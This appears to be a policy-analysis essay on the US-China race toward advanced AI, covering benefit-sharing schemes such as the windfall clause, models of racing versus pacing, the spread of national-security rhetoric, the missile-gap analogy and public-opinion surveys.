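Suppose two states agree that whichever develops AGI first will give part of its prize to the other. Each unit transferred lowers the winner's prize, A, and raises the loser's prize, B, by one, so the gap narrows by two. In the RAND example with prizes of 100 and 20, a transfer of 15 reduces temptation from 6 to zero, and a larger transfer produces a trust dilemma. With winner-take-all prizes of 120 and 0, the transfer must exceed 35 to produce one.

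The states also have to believe the promise to share, and the more they doubt it, the more confident each must be that its rival is holding back now. Suppose they agree on a transfer of 25 in the first example, and *q* is the chance that the winner pays. Each state then needs confidence of 1.6 − *q* that its rival is holding back. If payment is certain, 60 percent is enough. If *q* is 80 percent, the state needs 80 percent confidence, and if *q* is below 60 percent, no amount of confidence is enough.

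### The windfall clause

The best-known sharing proposal applies to companies. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI firms commit now to donating part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. The donations would benefit humanity broadly. The share increases with a firm's profits relative to world output:

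| Profits as a share of world output | Donated from profits in this range |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a firm earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes about $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profits.

Such a promise is cheap as long as nobody knows who will win. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected cost of about $649 million in present value for a firm with a 1 percent chance of earning those profits by 2060, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

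They think the clause has an advantage over most taxes because the money could cross borders, which might reduce hostile competition between countries. But they worry that firms would use loopholes or refuse to pay, and they don't think the clause alone could stop deliberate evasion. A court can order a company to pay, but it could do little if the company's own government forbade payments to a foreign rival.

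### Adding the clause to a safety race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. A firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The clause adds two quantities:

- τ, the share of the prize that the winner gives away
- *d*, donation enmity, which measures how much less a firm values the donated money than money of its own

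If *d* is 0, a firm is as happy to see the money go to the chosen causes as to keep it. If *d* is 1, it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. After a safe race, the payoffs are:

- Winner: 1 − τ*d*
- Loser: (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*)

The difference between them is (1 − τ)*e*, so a pledge of half the prize halves the gap. Firms then choose their safety levels as if enmity were

(1 − τ)*e* / (1 − τ*d*).

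The next table applies the formulas to two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a range of possible capabilities, µ, of 2. The firms sign before they know their own capabilities, and everyone's capabilities become public before the firms choose their safety levels.

| Pledge | Disaster risk (*d* = 0.3) | Expected payoff (*d* = 0.3) | Disaster risk (*d* = 0.6) | Expected payoff (*d* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
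| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.59 | 22% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.62 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0% | 0.40 |

A pledge of 10 percent, about what the firm in the $5 trillion example would owe, barely changes the danger. Only a pledge of the whole prize removes it completely. Two firms would both gain from that pledge if their donation enmity were below about 0.42. At an enmity of 0.6, the pledge would still make the race safe, but neither firm would want to sign it.

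Firms are more willing to sign when they have more competitors, because each expects less from an unrestrained race. With five firms, the limit on donation enmity rises to about 0.67, so a firm would accept a full pledge even if it disliked the chosen causes somewhat more than a rival's victory.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues also argue that an early clause is credible because firms would rarely want to leave once they learned one another's capabilities. Their formulas give weaker support for this claim when there are two firms. With a full pledge and *d* at 0.3, the leader gets 0.7. Without the clause, a leader more than 0.35 ahead in capability could be over 70 percent safe and keep the whole prize. Two firms with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 are that far apart about 68 percent of the time.

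A close race leaves more room for a deal. If the leader is only 0.2 ahead, it can manage a safety level of just 40 percent. A pledge of 68 percent of the prize would let it choose complete safety and roughly double its expected payoff, from 0.4 to 0.8. The clause therefore appeals least to the competitor with the largest lead, whose promise also matters most.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize

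Even if the prize were fully shared, developers would still have one reason to rush, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of this shared danger from that of the prize. The paper covers the same fast period of AI progress as Gan's model of halted leaders. In this paper's model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three.

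If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a basic stake, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that stake. Finishing earlier improves a company's chances of winning, but a company that is a year ahead of two equal rivals still wins only 55 percent of the time.

Racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06 percent and stretch the period to 69 months, during which safety research would continue.

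Gan compares the two outcomes by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard (the risk per month, added up over the whole period) for the companies to accept the delay. In the second row below, each company counts all the danger from its own research. In the third, speed has no effect on who wins.

| Situation | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Research share | Catastrophe risk |
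|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Race with full responsibility | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If companies first take full responsibility for their own danger, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

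The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates acts as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. Removing either cause therefore also weakens the other, and the effect attributed to whichever is removed first includes both reductions.

If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second, for an average of 44 percent. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the contest's strength to produce that choice rather than measuring it. When the danger is lower, companies have less reason to be careful, so a weaker contest is enough to produce the same choice.

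In the model, research would be this fast even without a contest if the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates are not specific to an all-out race. The 65 percent figure therefore depends on a high estimate of the risk.

Gan also varies the size of the prize without changing how much speed affects the odds of winning. This comes closest to testing what sharing the prize would do.

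| Loser's payoff as a share of the winner's | Research share | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 81% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 8.4% | 49% |
| 100% | 0.33% | 12% |

Raising the loser's payoff from a quarter to half of the winner's cuts the risk by about 26 points. Even with equal payoffs, the risk is twice what it would be under the common rule, because each company ignores the danger it imposes on the others.

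### Why full publication removes the contest

In Gan's model, sharing knowledge works better than sharing money. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, one company's discovery moves all of them forward together, so nobody can get ahead. One of them still wins the prize, but each has a one-in-three chance whatever it does. Each company's research also raises the danger at all three, so it can no longer treat most of that danger as somebody else's. Both causes of haste disappear, and the companies slow to the pace of the common rule.

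In practice, publishing research would share the prize only partly. A delay before publication gives the discoverer a head start, and companies can keep some research private. Those with the same knowledge may also differ in their ability to use it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that most open-source developers lack the computing power and money to put much pressure on the large laboratories. A country with fewer chips would face the same problem.

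Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the analysis, which is a serious gap for the international race. If only American companies published, Chinese companies could use the American discoveries and keep their own secret. Publication would end the contest between the two countries only if companies in both published and neither country had a large advantage in chips.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. It asks each company to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David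 Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It also does not share the prize, so in Gan's model each company has as much reason to race as before. If one company alone slowed to the common rule's pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule for everyone.

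Audits could still make the race safer by pushing companies to devote a larger share of their computing power to safety. If each raised its share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall to 54 percent. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Adding a common rule would lower the risk to 4 percent with the same share devoted to safety.

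Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work or whether they could support a later agreement. Outside evaluators who already had access to the companies could help verify compliance with a speed limit if governments adopted one. But the accord covers only American companies, so it gives Washington no new information about China and offers Beijing nothing.

### Money, access, technology and control

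In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources for AI development, access to AI systems, and profits. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* uses the same three categories. States might also want to share control, meaning a say in what the most powerful systems do.

| What the winner shares | What the loser gains | What the loser still has to fear |
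|---|---|---|
| Money | A higher income | The winner stops paying or uses force |
| Access | The use of advanced AI | The winner cuts off the service |
| Technology | The ability to build and run its own AI | The winner improves faster |
| Control | A veto over dangerous uses | The winner ignores the veto |

Shared income will not satisfy a government that fears subordination. In the earlier calculation, a 17 percent chance of subjugation restored the prisoner's dilemma even though the loser otherwise kept 80 percent of the winner's prize. The result is the same whether that 80 percent comes from the loser's own AI or from a generous winner. If the winner can still conquer the loser, sharing income raises B only in the cases where the winner chooses not to conquer it.

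Access to foreign AI can deepen the recipient's dependence. If a country's hospitals, banks and army run on it, the supplier can threaten to switch it off. Sharing the technology itself is harder to reverse, because a country that has copied a model's weights can keep running them. This makes the offer more credible, but also more dangerous if the recipient removes the safeguards or uses the model to catch up and race.

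Current American policy offers allies access to AI technology without shared control over it. At a February 2026 summit in India, American officials promoted the country's AI technology to allies and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes much further toward sharing, proposing that countries coordinate how they manage computing power, data, algorithms and chips, and provide resources to developing countries.

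In November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration calling for AI that is "widely available to all". The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to common evaluation methods, accountability and warnings about incidents. It contains no mechanism for transferring money or technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but neither the American nor the Chinese government did.

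Many of these proposals are also meant to do something other than end a race between two superpowers. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists economic development and technological self-determination among the usual reasons for sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing could persuade countries behind the frontier to join a treaty. A share of the benefits that would persuade a country with no chance of winning may have little appeal to China, which might win the whole prize.

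### A promise the winner can break

Two states should find it easiest to agree on sharing before they know who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Suppose the value of a share is proportional to its square root, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. A state with an even chance of winning would then accept any guaranteed share above a quarter, so two such states could agree on any split that gives each of them more than that.

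*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. This is the same commitment problem Powell describes, as in the example where a winner entitled to 70 could take another 30 from the loser. Bova and colleagues recognize a similar danger among firms, since a company with enormous profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

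Katzke and Futerman conclude that no realistic commitment between states can change their relative payoffs when survival is at stake. They cite a public statement as a relatively weak commitment device. In a trust dilemma, however, even a weak signal might help by raising each side's confidence in the other.

A winner's promise to share money may be more believable than a promise to share control. If the winner's economy were a hundred times as large as the loser's, giving the loser 1 percent of the winner's income would double the loser's income. The winner might pay that much to avoid unrest, refugees or sabotage. It would give up far more by sharing control, because the loser could then block things the winner wanted to do.

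### Early transfers

If a winner cannot bind itself later, the states could exchange something now. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), perhaps the most common way for one party to commit itself unconditionally is to take an action that is hard to reverse. A state that has already handed over money, chips or knowledge can't easily take them back.

But an unconditional gift would not slow the race. If a state receives 20 whatever happens next, all four of its payoffs rise by 20, so its temptation and fear stay the same. The state may even spend the money on racing.

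A deposit would work better. Suppose each state in the original RAND example places 7 with a neutral third party and forfeits it to the other if it alone accelerates. Then T falls from 66 to 59, S rises from 34 to 41, and R stays at 60. Temptation becomes −1 and fear falls to 9, so the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which holding back is rational only for a state at least 90 percent confident that its rival will do the same. The third party must be able to detect cheating and pay out before the cheater becomes strong enough to seize the deposit.

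States could also reward restraint step by step. Han, Pereira and colleagues model developers who give up some of their own speed to help a rival that has just behaved safely, for example by lending it staff or sharing knowledge (*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, 2020). In several scenarios, these rewards keep development safe and make it faster. Each reward depends on what the rival has already done, so nobody has to trust a promise about the distant future. However, the help could strengthen a rival that later cheats.

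Each country could also own part of the other's AI industry. A country's shares would be worth most if it lost the race, which is when it would need them. But the winning government could cancel foreign ownership by decree. Data centers on the loser's territory would be harder to confiscate, although they would lose value if the winner stopped supplying new chips and models.

### Joint projects

If the rivals built AGI together, neither would come first. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a project set up by treaty, with a mechanism for sharing the benefits fairly among member states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less exclusive Frontier AI Collaborative, which could acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack access. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that an ambitious version might reduce instability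 caused by competition between states.

A joint project would still have to keep its computers in some country, which could seize them, and departing scientists could take what they know to a national program. The MAGIC proposal assumes that some countries would join for the economic benefits and greater safety, even without access to MAGIC's internal research. But a superpower would probably want its own people inside the project and a way to shut down the computers.

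*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests choosing the agreement that gives the first state to break it the smallest increase in its chance of winning. The paper estimates that a perceived catastrophe risk of about 10 percent could keep two states in an agreement if winning were worth about 1.5 times the existing balance of power and cheating gave at most a 75 percent chance of winning.

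A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. It assumes that losing is worth nothing, staying in the agreement is worth 1, and a defector has a 75 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 1.5, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe, and an 11 percent risk removes the gain. If winning is worth 3, the risk has to reach 56 percent. If a project limited a defector's chance of winning to 60 percent, cheating would bring no gain in the first case even without a risk of catastrophe, but in the second case the risk would still have to reach 44 percent to remove the gain.

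### Mutual dependence

A winner is more likely to keep its promise to share the benefits if it still needs something from the loser. China controls important minerals, while the United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making advanced chips. If each side could stop the other's production, the loser could retaliate against a winner that didn't share.

This leverage may last only until the winner can replace what it imports. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about this when they discussed whether ASML could bargain with the owner of a superintelligence. If factories take years to build, the loser has that long to enforce the agreement and improve its own AI. But if robots can copy a supply chain within months, the winner could stockpile what it needs and stop paying once the substitutes are ready.

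Nuclear weapons make the winner depend on the loser for longer, because the winner needs the loser not to use them. But a threat of nuclear war is much more credible in response to an invasion than to a missed payment. If the loser's second-strike capability survives, a sharing agreement does not have to protect its independence, and the states can bargain over income and access alone. Otherwise, the loser has to trust the winner with its survival as well as its share of the money.

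## How national security rhetoric spreads first-mover beliefs

Governments have to choose between restraint and acceleration before anyone knows what transformative AI will be worth, so officials rely on what others tell them about the prize and the rival. A government persuaded that the winner will dominate estimates a larger gap between A and B, which increases both temptation and fear. Persuading it that China is already racing affects neither, but lowers its confidence that China would show restraint, which can be enough to start a race in a trust dilemma.

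### The American language of winning

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that the country leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world." He also said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead, but few people quoted that part. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reported that Putin's view of what the leader would gain had become common in the world's capitals, and that more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives.

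In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists the commission's main recommendations: more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. These measures would help the United States compete over many years, and none of them depends on the race having an end point.

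In 2024, the US-China Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The proposal treats acquiring AGI as the end of the race, and the comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests a single invention that one country completes first. The comparison leaves out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and achieved little in that time.

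The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. But the plan relies largely on getting other countries to adopt American technology, and David Sacks, one of the president's advisers, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Some of the advisers also doubted that AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Someone who hears only the words "global dominance" could easily imagine a decisive military advantage when the officials mostly mean market share.

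The slogans of 2026 are vaguer still. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is true by definition and leaves out what the winner would get. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He treated a rival's delay as a benefit in itself, which makes sense only if relative position matters.

### Chinese official language

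China's State Council published its own AI plan in July 2017. Its opening paragraph includes the aim of building a Chinese "first-mover advantage" in AI, so the idea is not exclusively American. The plan called for China to become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. English-language writers differ on how ambitious this goal was. CNAS described it as becoming "the global leader", which leaves no room for another country at the top, while Transformer described it as becoming "a world leader".

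Later Chinese documents differ more clearly from American ones. The table compares their wording.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | "Global dominance" (Action Plan, 2025) | Spreading AI through industry to strengthen the economy (AI+ Initiative, 2025) |
| Policy on AGI | "Racing to and acquiring" it (US-China Commission, 2024) | To "explore development paths" for it (Five-Year Plan, 2026) |
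| Historical comparison | The Manhattan Project | The steam engine, electricity and the internet |

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. Chinese leaders also talk more about cooperation. Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization.

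A government that wanted to win in secret might use the same mild language, so its actions are better evidence. Transformer finds no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would require. Chinese companies also invest far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the companies pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on AGI makes little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If those shortages explain China's restraint, its goals could change as its supply of chips grows.

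### Why the claims spread

Defense officials have to prepare for bad outcomes, and uncertainty increases the number they must consider. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, which makes miscalculation more likely. Alarming claims don't have to be very convincing to matter in this period. In the earlier example, a 17 percent chance of subjugation was enough to restore the prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who raises officials' estimate from 10 to 20 percent restores it too, even though the officials still consider subjugation unlikely.

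AI companies can gain from the same claims. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI also warned about China while calling for a larger military AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The timing doesn't prove that the warnings caused the increase, since the military might have wanted more AI anyway.

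Technology companies and investors also use the race to argue against regulation. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's submission for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

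Politicians in both parties talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, doing so at a Senate hearing that May, where Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, in which one speaker cautioned against copying China's existing regulations. Speakers can therefore argue against regulation by citing either China's speed or its rules.

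Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he points out that many prominent promoters of the story benefit through investments or looser regulation. He thinks the actual AGI race is mainly among American companies.

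In a 2026 study, *When the Chips Are Down*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues trace how technology companies and investors used the story of an AI race to promote their policies. Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, draws on that study. Anthropic used the race to argue for restricting chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology. The belief may have spread so widely partly because people could use it to support opposite policies.

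Money cannot explain all of it. Some early supporters of chip controls came from research on catastrophic risk and were sincerely worried about who would reach AGI first. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose former staff helped design the controls. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder. A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false.

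Repetition can make a claim seem better supported than it is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is racing to AGI, then reads a report that would be twice as likely to appear if China were racing. The official's estimate should rise to 33 percent. If the official instead hears the same report from a senator, a newspaper and a company, and counts each as independent evidence, the estimate rises to 67 percent. Confidence in China's restraint is then 33 percent instead of 67, so in the earlier games where restraint required 40 percent confidence, this mistake alone would lead the official to choose acceleration.

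Each country can also treat the other's statements as proof of a race. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to the Alibaba chief executive's superintelligence plan. The institute argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.

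American statements have the same effect in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If they lose that argument, American officials will have better evidence that China is racing.

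### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged its position in an arms race before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, an advisory panel told President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1961, while the United States would have 70. John F. Kennedy repeated the warning in the Senate and in his 1960 presidential campaign.

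Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, consistently gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. Eisenhower doubted the gap partly because American spy planes had found little sign of a large deployment, but the flights were secret, so he could not easily use them to answer his critics.

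In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to lower its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had four, a tenth as many as the United States. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that February that there was no missile gap.

The build-up went ahead anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. In 1967 McNamara said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. The false belief was only one cause, since the Air Force had wanted many more Minutemen and 1,000 was partly a compromise. The Soviet Union responded. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more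 than 1,000 intercontinental missiles of its own.

The United States was the frontrunner in this race but believed it was the laggard. That mistake could also be harmful in AI. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard keeps racing when the danger is within a certain range, so a frontrunner that thinks it is the laggard might race when its own interests favor a pause.

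Many Americans may be making this mistake now. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and a third weren't sure. Tests of released models, however, put American companies several months ahead. Officials have better information than the public, but they also did in the 1950s, when they made the same mistake.

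Satellite photographs could correct the exaggerated belief in a Cold War missile gap because analysts could count the launchers. Researchers can similarly test a rival's published models to judge who is ahead in AI. No comparable check can show how much a future superintelligence would be worth to its owner, so exaggerated beliefs about its value may last longer than exaggerated beliefs about who is ahead.

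### Whether race messages change opinion

The best-known experiment on messages about an AI arms race is by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The other three each read a short news article with a different message:

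- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two policies: investing more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and cooperating with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so a person's support for one policy barely predicted their support for the other.

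In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the appeal to stay ahead of China had no clear effect. The only clear effect came from the article quoting Musk, which lowered agreement with military investment by a reported 27 percent (the paper does not explain the unit). That article did not clearly raise support for cooperation.

This result is weaker than it appears. The article quoting Hawking also warned of a catastrophic war but did not have the same effect, so the messenger or the exact wording may have mattered. The result could also be due to chance, since three articles and two policies allow six comparisons with the group that read no article. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would still be 26 percent.

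The experiment also cannot show how the idea of a race affects opinion, because the comparison group had also just read that a race was beginning. The message about staying ahead may have failed because it added little to what everyone had already read. In a better test, some people would read about a race and others would read about the same AI investments with no mention of a race.

Newer studies address the question less directly. Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first. That 14-point increase is consistent with a fear of being the only state to hold back. However, a rival that already has a weapon is a better reason to build one than a slogan about a race.

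*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Across seven countries, including China, respondents on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Neither study tested messages about an AI race, but the results suggest that years of warnings about China have not persuaded most people to give up safety for speed.

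In the Pew Research Center survey, 43 percent of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. The share was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats, and 26 percent among adults under 30 and 56 percent among those 65 and older. People's behavior may also differ from what they say about the contest. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025.

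Public opinion may be a poor guide to official opinion. A few hundred people in government and AI companies make most of the decisions about the race, and they hear far more about it than a survey respondent who reads one short article.

### Whether the rhetoric describes a real race

People may talk about a race because one is taking place. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early about the language of racing but accepted that it also reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a limited number of talented researchers, and countries such as China had announced ambitious goals. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including weaker safety precautions and a greater chance of conflict. Race rhetoric can do some of this damage even without a race. As *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019)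 explains, developers who believe they are in a race may come to see ethical concerns as impediments and drop them.

The evidence of competition is stronger now. Zhang (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as competing for control of chips, models, supply chains and technical standards, and cites new American restrictions on Chinese electronics-testing laboratories. The Bank of China has announced a trillion-yuan investment in the AI industry, and Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Chinese laboratories are also close enough behind American ones to be real competitors.

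These facts are evidence that the two countries compete over AI, but much weaker evidence that either could gain lasting dominance by reaching AGI first, because a country would also invest in chips and protect its scientists in an ordinary economic rivalry. Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" fits the story of two governments racing to build a decisive superintelligence better than the competition as a whole.

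Triolo, writing in the Cairo Review, calls the arms race to AGI an apparent self-fulfilling prophecy, driven by each side's fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage. American chip controls, for example, gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and success would make it a more capable competitor. A government that learned its original fears were exaggerated could still face a determined rival.

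### The calls for pacing and their critics

In 2026, some employees of frontier AI companies began to use different language. Their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, treating speed as something countries could control together. In June, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) collected essays challenging the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between two superpowers.

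Amodei's September call for slower progress attracted more attention because he had done so much to popularize the idea of a decisive lead. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Amodei was also partly returning to an older position. In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, he warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Amodei's November proposals were more specific. He wanted the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block risky training. He still opposed a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would use up much of a three-month lead but less than half of an eight-month lead, so the disadvantage to the United States would depend heavily on how far behind China was and whether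 China waited too.

Critics attacked the motives behind the plan as well as its substance. Axios reported that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The charge is plausible, because a large company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. But critics of the race story have also accused AI companies of opposing regulation out of self-interest. If self-interest can explain both positions, people have to judge the proposals by their likely effects.

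In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law normally protects customers from companies that agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to improve models more slowly could look similar. The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to wait for a government to impose a common pace.

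President Trump has described AI development as a race. The New York Times reported in mid-September that he thought a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him saying, "We are leading China, and all others". He presented this lead as something to keep, though it could also be a reason to slow down, since the country in front has more time to spare.

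People who propose cooperation with China can face suspicion. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he discussed international AI regulation with two Chinese scientists at the Capitol. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

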